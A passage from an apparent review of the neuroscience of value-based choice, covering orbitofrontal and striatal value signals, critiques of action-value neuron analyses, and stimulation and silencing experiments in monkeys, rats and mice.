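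Researchers can test whether a neuron's firing is linked to choice by using its natural variation between trials. When a monkey is nearly indifferent between juices A and B, it takes A on some trials and B on others, although the offers are identical. If offer value cells drive the choice, those that encode the value of A should fire slightly more on the trials when the monkey takes A. *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2013) found no such relation for offer value cells. The activity of chosen juice cells before the offers appeared did predict the choice.

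This is only weak evidence against the comparison account. Rustichini and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.01 between the random fluctuations of two neurons that follow the same juice. If a choice depends on many nearly independent neurons, no single neuron will predict it well. The early activity of the chosen juice cells is also hard to interpret, because it could influence the choice or merely reflect a bias that arose elsewhere. To find out whether the brain compares these values, researchers have to change the activity. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison without altering the offer values.

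## Do striatal neurons hold action values that guide choice?

The value cells of the orbitofrontal cortex encode how much a juice is worth, regardless of where it appears. But a monkey has to move to get its juice, so the brain might also assign values to movements. An *action value* is the expected reward of a particular action, such as turning a handle to the left. If grape juice switches from the left side to the right, the value of the juice stays the same, but the value of turning left falls.

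Researchers have looked for action values mainly in the striatum, because it helps select actions and receives the dopamine signal that could train those values. A neuron that represents the value of turning left must do so even on trials when the animal turns right. Otherwise, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) point out in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, it might represent only the reward expected from the action the animal is about to take.

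### Recordings before and after the choice

Samejima and colleagues (2005), in *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum*, trained two monkeys to hold a handle in the centre for a second and then turn it left or right. Each turn earned either 0.2 ml of water or 0.07 ml. The chance of the larger drink for each direction stayed fixed for a block of 30 to 150 trials and then changed, so the monkeys had to learn which turn was better. If the small drink counts as 0 and the large one as 1, an action's value is simply its chance of earning the large drink. Apart from a block with even chances on both sides, there were four kinds of block:

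| Left value | Right value | Better turn | Left minus right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Left | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Right | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Left | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Right | −0.4 | 1.4 |

A neuron that tracks the value of turning left should change its firing between the first two blocks but not between the last two. The monkey's preferred turn reverses in both comparisons, so a neuron that tracks the movement should change its firing in both.

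Samejima and colleagues recorded 504 neurons and analysed the 142 that were active enough during the one-second hold. Firing depended only on the left action's value in 24 neurons (17%) and only on the right action's value in 31 (22%). Another 16 (11%) followed the difference between the two values, and one followed value regardless of the action. Of the 55 neurons that followed a single action's value, 12 also correlated with the chosen turn or its timing, leaving 43. The researchers describe these as more than a third of the sample, but 43 of 142 is 30%.

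The researchers also estimated action values from each monkey's past choices and rewards, and these estimates predicted its next choices. They took this as a sign that the neurons help select the action. But the prediction used only behaviour, so it would have succeeded equally well if the striatum stored values for learning and another area made the choice.

In *Value Representations in the Primate Striatum during Matching Behavior*, Lau and Glimcher (2008) recorded from the caudate nucleus of monkeys choosing between eye movements. The activity of one group of neurons varied with the values of particular actions. The activity of another group varied with the value of the action the monkey chose, mostly just before the movement or after it. They suggested that the first group may contribute to the choice and the second to updating values afterwards.

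Even if the striatum supplies the values that guide choice, action selection may begin elsewhere. *Action selection and action value in frontal-striatal circuits* compared the dorsal striatum with the lateral prefrontal cortex in monkeys. The striatum represented action values more strongly, but the cortex represented the selected action earlier and more strongly.

### When two slow series look related

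Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argued that none of the published recordings had established action values in the striatum. Their first objection was that slow drift in a neuron's firing can be mistaken for a value signal. A learned value changes slowly because each outcome moves it only a little, and a neuron's firing may also drift, for instance as the animal gets full, tired or bored. Two slowly changing series often correlate by chance, and the standard statistical test underestimates how often because it treats every trial as independent evidence.

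A session of $n$ trials is worth roughly this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} a_k b_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is the correlation between a neuron's firing on one trial and its firing $k$ trials later, and $b_k$ is the same correlation for the value. Suppose both are $0.9^k$ and the session has 174 trials. The sum is then about 4.26, and the session is equivalent to only 18 independent trials. In the standard test, a correlation is significant if it exceeds about 0.15, which should happen by chance 5% of the time. With 18 effective trials, it happens about half the time. Real spike counts are noisier, but even if slow drift makes up only a fifth of their variation, the false positive rate is about 22%.

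Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing drifted randomly and was unrelated to any task. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when just under 10% would be expected by chance. It also classified 42% of the simulated neurons that did follow an action value as action-value neurons, so it did not distinguish the two populations.

They then paired real recordings with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The analysis classified 36% of the neurons sampled from a monkey's motor cortex as "action-value neurons", along with 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% from the ventral striatum and neighbouring ventral pallidum of rats. Longer sessions don't solve the problem, because the threshold for significance falls as trials accumulate while the neuron's firing rate keeps drifting.

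To correct for this, they compared each neuron with the action values from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron that really follows an action value should correlate more strongly with the values from its own session. When they applied this test to the 214 rat neurons, now paired with the correct sessions, the share classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, and about 2% would be expected by chance. The test can detect real action values, since it found 29% of the simulated action-value neurons, although at a more lenient threshold.

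They could not reanalyse Samejima's neurons because the raw data were not public, but the published counts offer a hint. If a neuron's firing rate only drifts, its accidental correlations with the left and right values should have the same sign about as often as opposite signs. Samejima and colleagues found 16 neurons that followed the difference between the two values and only one that followed value regardless of the action. Drift alone probably wouldn't produce this imbalance, but neurons that represent a policy would.

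### How a policy passes for a value

The second objection would apply even if no neuron drifted. A neuron that carries the monkey's tendency to turn left should change its firing in both of Samejima's comparisons, because the better turn reverses in both. But firing is noisy, so the test may miss one of the changes. If it detects each change independently a third of the time, it will find both changes in one ninth of these policy neurons and exactly one change in four ninths. The analysis labels the second group as action-value neurons because it treats an undetected change as no change.

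To measure the error, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that stores only a leaning towards one action or the other and never computes a value. They also simulated neurons that followed the learner's probability of choosing each action. The standard analysis classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons and 14% as following the difference between the two action values. Researchers often add the animal's actual choice to the statistical model to guard against this confusion, but doing so reduced the share misclassified as action-value neurons only from 38% to 36%.

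The sum of the two values offers a better test. Across the four blocks in the table, the sum is uncorrelated with the difference, so a policy neuron should correlate only with the difference, while a neuron that follows the left value should correlate with both. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommended mixing the reward probabilities from trial to trial, marking each pair with a colour, and testing the neurons only after the animal has learned the probabilities. In simulations, this procedure identified 32% of the action-value neurons and misclassified 5% of the policy neurons and 0.2% of the drifting ones.

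### What survived reanalysis

*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* was a reply from researchers whose own earlier recordings were open to these objections. They reanalysed data from 27 rats choosing between two arms of a maze and from three monkeys. They also simulated neurons that were unrelated to the task but had the same correlation in firing from one trial to the next as their real neurons. The standard test wrongly identified just over 10% of these as action-value neurons, which is more than the expected 5% but far less than 42%. However, neurons with the same trial-to-trial correlation can still differ in how far their firing drifts over tens of trials, the timescale on which the rats were learning.

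Another of their tests addresses slow drift more directly. They split each neuron's firing over the session into slow and fast waves, then randomly shifted the timing of each wave while keeping its strength. The resulting artificial signal drifts about as much as the real neuron's firing but is unrelated to the task. More neurons than expected by chance had stronger correlations in their real firing than in the artificial signals. This was true in every region they tested in rats, including the dorsomedial and ventral striatum, except the dorsolateral striatum.

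The researchers also argued that comparing a neuron's activity with action values from other sessions can be too strict a test. Their sessions all had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side switched at every new block, so the values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall either together or in opposition. A real action-value neuron would also correlate with the values from other sessions, and the test would reject it. Even under this test, the striatum had more action-value neurons than expected by chance.

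Drift therefore doesn't explain all the striatal signals, but the policy objection is harder to answer. In every rat region, the sum of the two values influenced activity more than their difference did, so the neurons didn't carry policy alone. The researchers concluded that neurons mix these signals with action values in proportions that vary continuously across neurons. In that case, the number of "action-value neurons" depends on the threshold chosen. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had made a similar point, and suggested studying the spread of signals across a population instead of classifying single cells.

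The monkeys' trials came in mixed order, which removes the problem of drift. But colours and dots on the screen showed the size and delay of each drink, so the neurons might have followed the values of these cues instead of the values of the eye movements.

A more recent study, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), recorded 5,109 units in the striatum of eight mice to test where the signals come from. Stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create striatal signals that followed the mice's estimated action values. This is good evidence that dopamine can train such signals, but it is less informative about whether they are action values. Dopamine could also train a policy, and a value model fitted to the resulting choices would still produce plausible action values.

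### Predicting reward and choosing actions

O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, tested whether different parts of the striatum handle prediction and action. They drew on models in which a "critic" learns to predict reward and an "actor" learns which actions lead to it. They scanned people in one task where rewards depended on their choices and in a matched task where rewards did not. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with prediction errors in both tasks, as expected of a critic, whereas activity in the dorsal striatum did so only when people were choosing.

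The result is consistent with an actor in the dorsal striatum, but it doesn't show whether the actor stores action values or only a preference for one action (a policy), since a prediction error could update either. Samejima and colleagues thought their recordings counted against the actor–critic account because many more neurons seemed to encode action values than the upcoming turn. That argument is weaker if some of the apparent action-value neurons encoded policy instead.

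Recordings from single neurons partly support the division. Cai, Kim and Lee (2011), in *Heterogeneous Coding of Temporally Discounted Values in the Dorsal and Ventral Striatum*, studied monkeys choosing between drinks after different delays. Neurons in both the caudate nucleus and the ventral striatum tracked delay-discounted values with a similar time course. But caudate activity tended to reflect the difference between the two values, which is useful for choosing, while ventral striatal activity tended to reflect their sum, which is closer to the value of the whole situation. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* similarly found that, in rats, the tendency to reflect the sum was stronger in the ventral striatum than in the dorsal parts.

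A better situation also makes an animal try harder, so a signal for the sum could reflect motivation. Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, separated value from motivation with the threat of punishment, as Roesch and Olson had done in monkeys. A rat smelled one of three odours, and then a light showed which of two wells to go to. A correct response earned three drops of sugar water after the first odour and one drop after the second or third. After the third odour, a mistake also brought bitter quinine. The rats moved faster for the large reward and under threat than for the small reward without the threat, and they made fewer mistakes under threat.

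Of 333 neurons, 111 fired more when the rat smelled the odour. Of these, 57 also fired more when the sugar water arrived. As a group, they fired most for the large reward and least under threat, so their activity tracked value. Another 34 of the 111 fired less when the sugar water arrived. As a group, they fired more for both the large reward and the threat than for the plain small reward, so their activity tracked motivation.

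The evidence for the motivation group is weaker. Only about seven of the 34 neurons individually fired significantly more under threat than for the plain small reward, and about three did the opposite. Drift probably does not explain either group's responses, since the odours came in mixed order. The rats did not yet know which way to go when they smelled the odour, so the value signal must have been independent of any particular movement, as a critic requires.

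Other recordings fit less neatly with a division between a ventral critic and a dorsal actor. *Neuronal Representation of Object Choice in the Striatum of the Monkey* describes 375 neurons recorded in a task where monkeys chose an object before they chose a movement. The activity of some neurons depended on the object on offer, and that of others on the object chosen. Most of these neurons did not also track the movement. The striatum, which receives input from the orbitofrontal cortex, may therefore carry values of goods as well as of actions. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) reports that activity in monkeys' ventral striatum shifted from reflecting an option's value to reflecting the selection of an action. Stimulation there also influenced the monkeys' choices, which would not be expected if the region only predicted reward for learning.

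### Shifting a choice with light

In *Transient stimulation of distinct subpopulations of striatal neurons mimics changes in action value* (Tai, Lee and colleagues, 2012), mice chose between a left and a right port and had to learn from recent rewards which was better. On some trials, while the mouse was choosing, the researchers used light to activate either D1 or D2 neurons in the dorsal striatum on one side of the brain. Activating D1 neurons made the mouse more likely to choose the port on the opposite side, and activating D2 neurons made it more likely to choose the port on the same side. The effect was much weaker if the light came after the mouse had begun to respond.

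The size of the shift depended on the mouse's recent rewards, just as if the light had added a fixed amount to one action's value. Under the softmax rule, an addition of $\Delta$ to the left value gives

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\beta(Q_L - Q_R) + \beta\Delta]}}$$

where $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are the two action values. With $\beta = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, a mouse that would have gone left half the time now does so 73% of the time. A mouse that already favoured the left 90% of the time goes there 96% of the time. Recent rewards matter because they determine how strong the preference was before the light came on.

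An agent without action values would respond in the same way. If it stores only a leaning $h$, and the light adds an amount $c$ to it,

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h + c)}}$$

With $c = 1$, the probabilities again rise from 50% to 73% and from 90% to 96%. The dependence on recent rewards comes from the S-shaped curve that both agents share, so it can't show which of them the mouse resembles. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein drew the same conclusion about stimulation experiments, since a policy can change without any value changing.

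How much the mouse learns after the choice could distinguish the two accounts. If the light temporarily raised the left value from 0.5 to 0.7, and the brain used that same value to compute the prediction error, then a reward of 1 on the left would produce an error of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the mouse should learn less from it. If the light changed only the mouse's leaning, the error would stay at 0.5. Finding no effect on learning would be harder to interpret, because the light's effect might have worn off before the reward arrived.

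Stimulating striatal neurons can also affect an action already under way. Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues, in *Striatal ensembles specify and control ongoing actions at fine motor resolution*, trained mice to push or pull with the same forelimb muscles. Small groups of D1 and D2 neurons distinguished the two actions equally well, and activating these groups biased the action as the mouse performed it. The light could have caused some of the bias in Tai's mice in the same way, by favouring a turn to one side without changing the reward the mouse expected there. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also cite a study in which damage to the dorsal striatum did not impair the learning of action values. If that result holds more generally, the striatum can bias choices without being the only place where the brain learns action values.

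## Does altering orbitofrontal activity alter choices?

Stimulating a mouse's striatum can shift its choice by favouring one movement, without changing the value of either option. Such a movement bias is a less plausible explanation in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, where neurons' activity depends mostly on the goods themselves, regardless of where they appear. If stimulation there changes which juice a monkey takes, whichever side the juice is on, it has probably affected how the brain values or compares the juices.

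### Adding value to two juices at once

An electrode in the orbitofrontal cortex cannot easily stimulate only the cells that track the value of one juice, because cells for apple juice and grape juice are mixed together. Earlier experiments on vision did not have this problem because in the middle temporal area, which responds to moving objects, neurons that prefer the same direction of motion sit together in columns. A current of about 10 microamps (µA) excites mainly one column, and the monkey more often reports the direction that column prefers. A current of 40 µA also excites columns with other preferences and makes the reports less accurate. In the orbitofrontal cortex, even a weak current excites cells for both juices, and if both values rise equally, the choice should stay the same.

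Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, got round this by using range adaptation, since the same extra firing stands for more value when a juice's range is wide. Suppose offers of juice A are worth between 0 and 6 drops of juice B, and offers of B run from 0 to 3 drops. If the current raises firing in both groups of cells by 5% of their full range, it adds 0.3 to the value of A and 0.15 to the value of B. A monkey that used to treat one drop of A as equal to 2 drops of B should now hold out for 2.15. In general, the exchange rate $\rho$ should change by

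$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\delta r}{\Delta r}\,(\Delta V_A - \Delta V_B)$$

where $\delta r$ is the added firing, $\Delta r$ is the cells' full range of firing, and $\Delta V_A$ and $\Delta V_B$ are the ranges of value on offer, in drops of B. The current should therefore favour the juice with the wider range. The prediction also needs most offer value cells to fire more as value rises, because otherwise the effects would cancel. About three quarters of them do.

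*Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices* (Shi, 2021) gives the full results from 97 sessions with two monkeys. The researchers applied a 50 µA current on a random half of the trials, for the one second that both offers were on the screen. The change in exchange rate correlated with the difference between the ranges at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference in range explained about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions. The effect was modest but went in the predicted direction in both animals. The current also made the monkeys respond faster, as they normally do when the juice they choose is worth more.

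A referee pointed out that if the monkeys also chose the juice with the wider range more often, the current might merely have confused them and made them fall back on their usual choice. The monkeys did tend to choose that juice more often, so the researchers separately analyzed 31 sessions in which choices had been split almost evenly. The correlation in those sessions was at least 0.45. In 33 other comparisons, they ran two sessions back to back with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the amounts on offer. The exchange rate again tended to move as predicted. These paired sessions are the most convincing evidence in the study, because neither the taste of the juices nor the position of the electrode can explain the result.

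The current changed the choice on the same trial, which a signal used only for learning should not do. Artificial activity in the orbitofrontal cortex can therefore affect choice much as a change in value would.

### Strong currents and noisy choices

In their other experiment, Ballesta and colleagues showed the two juices one after the other, for half a second each, and applied a current of at least 100 µA, usually 125 µA, during one of them. The monkeys' choices shifted towards the juice shown without current, both in the 29 sessions with current during the first juice and in the 25 with current during the second. In one example session, the bias towards the second juice rose from 0.02 to 0.07, where 0 means order makes no difference. The shift also appeared at 50 µA but not at 25 µA.

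Strong current also made choices noisier, so they depended less on the amounts offered, but only when it was applied during the second offer. A monkey can't compare two juices until it has seen both offers, so the researchers suggested the current had disrupted the comparison.

The same referee asked why a disruption would bias the monkey towards the other juice instead of only adding noise, since strong currents excite neurons rather than silence them. Ballesta and colleagues replied that a strong current can "hijack" a cell. The artificial impulses collide with the natural ones, and the cell then sends the same signal whatever is on the screen. If both juices are worth 6 and the current hijacks 10% of the cells in each group while juice A is on the screen, the real signal for A falls to 5.4. The signal for B, which the monkey sees at a different time, remains 6. The artificial signal adds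 the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the monkey leans towards B.

They also proposed that cells already firing for the juice on the screen have less room to fire faster, so the current adds more value to the absent juice. The referee pointed out that this conflicts with the linear responses the range experiment assumes. The researchers agreed this was a good question but could answer it only partly.

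Another referee doubted that the noise showed a comparison in the orbitofrontal cortex, because strong currents can also excite fibres that pass through it between other areas. The referee also argued that an area comparing the juices must still hold the value of the first while the second is on the screen. The current should then disturb both values and produce a weaker bias, but the bias was just as strong. Ballesta and colleagues answered that, in their recordings, offer value cells do not keep firing for the first juice after it disappears. Its value seems instead to set the starting activity of the chosen juice cells, which the current may affect differently. The comparison could therefore still happen in the orbitofrontal cortex, but the reply isn't evidence that it does, and the researchers toned down their claim.

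### A weaker current

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa tested this again in 2022 with currents of 5 to 15 µA, which are unlikely to reach beyond the orbitofrontal cortex. They used the same two monkeys and sequence of juices. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, choices became noisier in the 42 sessions with current during the second juice, but not in the 49 with current during the first. Current during the second juice did not change the exchange rate or the order bias. It also did not increase errors, slow responses, or make the monkeys default to one side or to their last choice.

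If the current had made the values noisy, it should have had an effect during either juice, so the researchers concluded that it disrupted the comparison and did not alter the offer values. The same pattern counts against models in which each look at an option moves the decision a little towards it, because current during the first juice should then have had an effect too. But noise in the first juice's value might have faded during the half-second gap between the juices, if another area still held a record of the offer, while the brain may have used the second value immediately, before any noise could fade.

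The effect of current strength is also odd, because choices became noisier at 5–15 µA and at 125 µA but not at 25 or 50 µA. The researchers speculate that very weak currents mainly excite small inhibitory neurons and upset a balance that the comparison depends on, while intermediate currents excite both kinds of neuron and preserve the balance. They did not test this by recording how the neurons responded to the current. Until someone does, or repeats the result in other monkeys, the evidence that orbitofrontal activity contributes to comparison is weaker than the evidence that added activity can bias a choice.

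### Silencing the area in monkeys

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex can show that it is necessary for a choice, but stimulating it cannot. Stimulation feeds false signals into a working brain, and these can disturb a choice that other areas would have made well without the orbitofrontal cortex.

Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, trained two monkeys to choose between bars on a screen. A bar's brightness showed how many drops of juice the monkey would get (1, 2 or 4), and its length showed how many trials of work the monkey would have to complete first (1, 2 or 4). The bars appeared one after the other and then together. While the second bar was on the screen, the firing of 56 of 256 orbitofrontal neurons varied with the difference between the two values. By the time of the choice,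 the firing of only 12 varied with this difference, while that of 53 varied with the value of the chosen option.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into area 13 on both sides of the brain. They had recorded the value signals in this area, which is the rear part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The monkeys chose the worse option more often than after an injection of salt water, but only when the two options were close in value. They also took longer over close choices than over easy ones, which makes a general problem with movement unlikely. The drug acts throughout a session, so it could have affected learning as well as choice. However, the bars' meanings were fixed and familiar, so the monkeys had little to learn.

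### Rats that chose as before

Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues found no such effect in rats. They adapted the juice task to food pellets in six flavours, with two touchscreens showing the flavour and number of pellets on offer. The rats traded flavour against number much as monkeys do, and their exchange rates were transitive. In 2017 the group silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex during the choice, and the exchange rates stayed the same.

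One possible explanation was that they had silenced the wrong part of the orbitofrontal cortex, since human scans place the common value signal nearer the midline. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) describes the follow-up. Six rats received a protein that silences neurons under green light. On half the trials, the light shone from the moment the rat could start the trial until it touched a screen. In other sessions the researchers blocked the fibre, so no light reached the brain when the laser switched on.

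The average exchange rate was 1.65 (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 1.74) with or without the light that silenced the area. If the area had supplied the value of each flavour, silencing it should have pushed the rate towards one pellet for one, and the researchers calculated that they would have detected a change of about a tenth. Silencing also made the choices no noisier, and they remained transitive.

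A lack of effect is only informative if the silencing worked. In brain slices from three of the rats, light made the neurons fire less. Four rats also did a task in which each pellet required more lever presses than the last. They gave up about two pellets sooner under light, although they ate just as much when food was freely available. In the 2017 study, the check was a devaluation test, in which silencing stopped rats from adjusting their responses to a food cue after the food had lost its value. The silencing did not change their economic choices.

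The journal first rejected the 2018 paper over this issue. A referee thought that testing had begun two or three weeks after surgery, when the neurons might not yet have made enough of the protein, and that the checks were done much later. Gardner and colleagues explained that testing had begun after seven or eight weeks and continued for another eight, with no effect early, midway or late. The referee also asked whether any manipulation had been shown to shift exchange rates in this task, and they knew of none. Their checks therefore showed that the light affected neurons and other behaviour, but did not show that the choice task could detect a loss of value signals.

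The laser also switched off before the pellets arrived, so the orbitofrontal cortex could work normally when the rat learned from the outcome. The experiment would therefore have missed any role the region plays in learning.

### Mice and rats that did not

In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Masaru Kuwabara and colleagues gave mice a choice between water and sugar water. An odour on each side identified the drink, and the strength of the odour indicated the amount. The researchers silenced the lateral orbital area, the probable counterpart of the monkey's central orbitofrontal cortex, by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons.

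In all seven mice, choices became noisier, and the exchange rate rose in some sessions and fell in others. Light had no such effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein. In two of the seven, inhibitory neurons throughout the brain carried the protein, so light might have silenced neighbouring areas that handle smell or movement. The other five had the protein injected only into the target area, and their results were the same. With the area silenced, the mice tended to repeat their previous choice or keep licking on one side.

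These results show that the area matters for the task, but not necessarily because it compares values. The mice had to judge the strength of an odour, and judging it less accurately would also make their choices noisier. Unlike in monkeys, the neurons represented the offers according to their side, so silencing them could have interfered with choosing a direction.

*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore et al., 2023) reports that silencing either the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex or the dorsomedial striatum, to which it sends fibres, impaired economic choices in rats, as did silencing only the connection between them. Cortical activity reflected the direction of the coming choice before striatal activity did, and the timing was related to how accurate the choices were. This suggests that the cortex passes information about the choice to the striatum.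 But activity in both areas mostly reflected the spatial features of the task, so that information may be about direction rather than value.

### What could explain the conflict

A difference between primates and rodents cannot explain the conflicting results, because silencing impaired choices in Gore's rats but not in Gardner's. Species may still matter in other ways, since value signals depend less on location in monkeys than in rodents.

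Different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex have different jobs. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* explains that in devaluation tests, healthy monkeys that have eaten their fill of one food avoid the object that hides it. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* reports that monkeys needed area 13 to update the food's value while they were eating, but not to choose afterwards. For the choice, they needed area 11, about 5 mm further forward. Setogawa's monkeys did need area 13 to choose, but only between options of similar value. The choice in a devaluation test is easier because the monkey is sick of one of the foods.

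*Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex* (Panayi and Killcross, 2018) reports that lateral lesions stopped rats from adjusting their responses to food cues after the food was devalued, but not from adjusting actions that earned food. Damage to either the front or the rear of the lateral area impaired this adjustment to cues, but only damage to the rear impaired learning when the cues' meanings were reversed. Location could therefore explain some of the conflict. Gardner's group silenced the lateral and medial parts in separate studies, so one part may also have compensated for the other. Silencing Gore's target in Gardner's task would test the first explanation, and silencing both of Gardner's targets at once would test the second.

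The two groups may have silenced the area to different degrees. Gardner's group inhibited the output neurons directly, while Kuwabara's group excited inhibitory neurons because this often shuts down a region's output more fully. In Gardner's slices, light reduced firing but did not abolish it, and the remaining activity might be enough to support a familiar choice. But Gardner's method abolished the effect of devaluation in 2017, so this explanation requires that incomplete silencing disrupt the effect of devaluation but spare economic choice.

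Gardner's rats had chosen between the same flavours for weeks, so another brain system might have taken over these choices. Gardner and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Processing in lateral orbitofrontal cortex is required to estimate subjective preference*. They gave trained rats either new amounts of a familiar pair of flavours or a new pairing of familiar flavours. Without silencing of the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, rats handled the new amounts as well as the old ones, so they had not simply memorised a response to each display. They struggled at first with new pairings, and silencing made this worse.

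This is the best-supported explanation of the earlier null results in rats, because the same group found an effect when it changed the novelty of the choice. It doesn't extend easily to other animals. Setogawa's monkeys were highly practiced (one made more than 40,000 choices during the recordings alone), and Kuwabara's mice chose repeatedly between the same two drinks, yet silencing impaired choice in both species.

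Researchers distinguish *cached* values, which are stored, from *inferred* values, which the animal works out when needed. Jones and colleagues (2012) separated the two in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Supports Behavior and Learning Using Inferred But Not Cached Values*. Rats first learned that cue A led to cue B, with no food, and later that B led to food. The researchers then presented A and B alone.

Temporal-difference learning gives A no value here. B is worth nothing in the first stage, so the error at the step from A to B is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. B gains value in the second stage, but A never appears in that stage, so its value stays at 0. A rat that expects food after A must therefore have combined what it learned in the two stages. When the orbitofrontal cortex was silenced during the test, rats stopped responding to A as a sign of food but still responded to B. The orbitofrontal cortex was also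 necessary for new learning that relied on an inferred value, but not for learning that relied on a cached one.

The distinction explains why silencing in Gardner's 2017 study abolished the effect of devaluation, which requires the rat to work out a cue's new worth, but spared familiar choices. It also fits the difficulty that unsilenced rats first had with new pairings of flavours they knew well. If the brain kept a ready value for every flavour on a single scale, these rats should have been able to compare the flavours immediately. Their difficulty suggests that they had to work out at least part of the comparison, although the unfamiliar pairing alone may have unsettled them. The result in Kuwabara's mice is again hard to explain this way, because the odours had fixed meanings and cached values should have been enough.

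These experiments only partly separate the effects of practice and inference, because a new pairing is unpractised and also requires inference. Researchers could separate the two by letting rats practise a choice thoroughly, devaluing one of the foods, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex when the rats next make that choice.

### A map of the task

Robert Wilson, Yael Niv and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the orbitofrontal cortex holds a map of the states an animal might be in during a task. The map matters most when the animal cannot see everything that defines its state, such as what just happened or whether it is full. Orbitofrontal firing would still vary with value, because states lead to different rewards, but other areas could store the values and make the choice.

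This view explains the results on devaluation and inference, and why silencing leaves familiar choices intact when the screen shows everything the rat needs. It fits less well with the results from Kuwabara's mice, whose odours were present throughout the offer. It also fits less well with the range experiment in monkeys, because a disturbed map could bias choices in many ways, while the offer value account predicted a bias towards the juice with the wider range.

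But the map view could explain the 2022 result. The weak current made choices noisier only when it was applied during the display of the second juice, after the first had disappeared and the monkey had to remember it. The current may have disturbed that memory rather than the comparison. Applying 5–15 µA while both juices are on the screen would test this. If the current disrupts the comparison, it should still make choices noisier when the monkey has nothing to remember.

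## Can a value signal serve learning but not choice?

In a juice task, an animal picks a drink and then learns about that same drink, so a neuron that tracks the drink's value could serve either choice or learning. Miller and colleagues gave rats a task in which the value of what they chose differed from the value of what they learned about, then recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex and silenced it.

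### Choosing at one step, learning at the next

In this task, a rat pokes its nose into a series of holes, or ports. It first picks one of two choice ports. One of two outcome ports then becomes available, and a sound indicates which. The rat cannot choose between the outcome ports. It goes to the available one and gets either a drop of water or nothing.

One choice port leads to the left outcome port 80% of the time and to the right one 20% of the time, and the other choice port does the reverse. These odds stay fixed for each rat. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, but these probabilities swap without warning after ten or more trials.

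To do well, the rat has to learn about the outcome ports and use that knowledge to pick a choice port. In Miller and colleagues' model, each outcome port $o$ has a learned value $V(o)$, and the rat works out the value of each choice port $c$ afresh on every trial:

$$Q(c) = \sum_o P(o \mid c)\,V(o)$$

Suppose the left outcome port is worth 0.7 and the right one 0.3, and each choice port leads to the outcome port on the same side with probability 0.8. Going left is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and going right 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The rat goes left, but this time the uncommon transition happens and the right outcome port lights up. The rat chose an option worth 0.62 but is about to learn about a port worth 0.3.

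If water arrives, the prediction error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.5, the right outcome port's value rises to 0.65. The model moves the unvisited port's value by the same amount in the opposite direction, to 0.35, because one port is good when the other is bad. Going left is now worth 0.41 and going right 0.59, so the rat should switch sides even though it got water after going left. A rat that credited the water to its last choice would go left again.

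All the rats behaved more like the planner. They were more likely to repeat a rewarded choice, and to abandon an unrewarded one, after a common transition than after an uncommon one. Miller and colleagues combined these tendencies over the last three trials into a "planning index". The rats also tended to repeat earlier choices whatever the outcome, and many favoured one side or reacted to uncommon transitions regardless of reward. But adding rules that credit a choice port directly with reward did not improve the model's fit. Such rules would have given the choice ports stored values, which the analysis of the recordings would have had to take into account.

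### Small signals, unequally shared

The researchers recorded 477 units in six rats, where a unit is the activity of one neuron or a few neighbouring ones. They ran each rat's fitted model on its actual choices and rewards to estimate the values on every trial, then tested how well three of these values predicted firing: the value of the outcome port the rat visited, the difference in value between the two choice ports, and the value of the choice port it chose.

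These values correlate with things the rat does and sees. A neuron that fires for leftward choices will also seem to prefer trials on which left is worth more, because the rat goes left more often on those trials. The analysis therefore counted only what each variable explained after all the others had been taken into account:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{E_{\text{without}} - E_{\text{all}}}{E_{\text{without}}}$$

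Here $E_{\text{all}}$ is the squared error of a statistical model that predicts firing from every variable, and $E_{\text{without}}$ is the error when the model lacks the variable in question.

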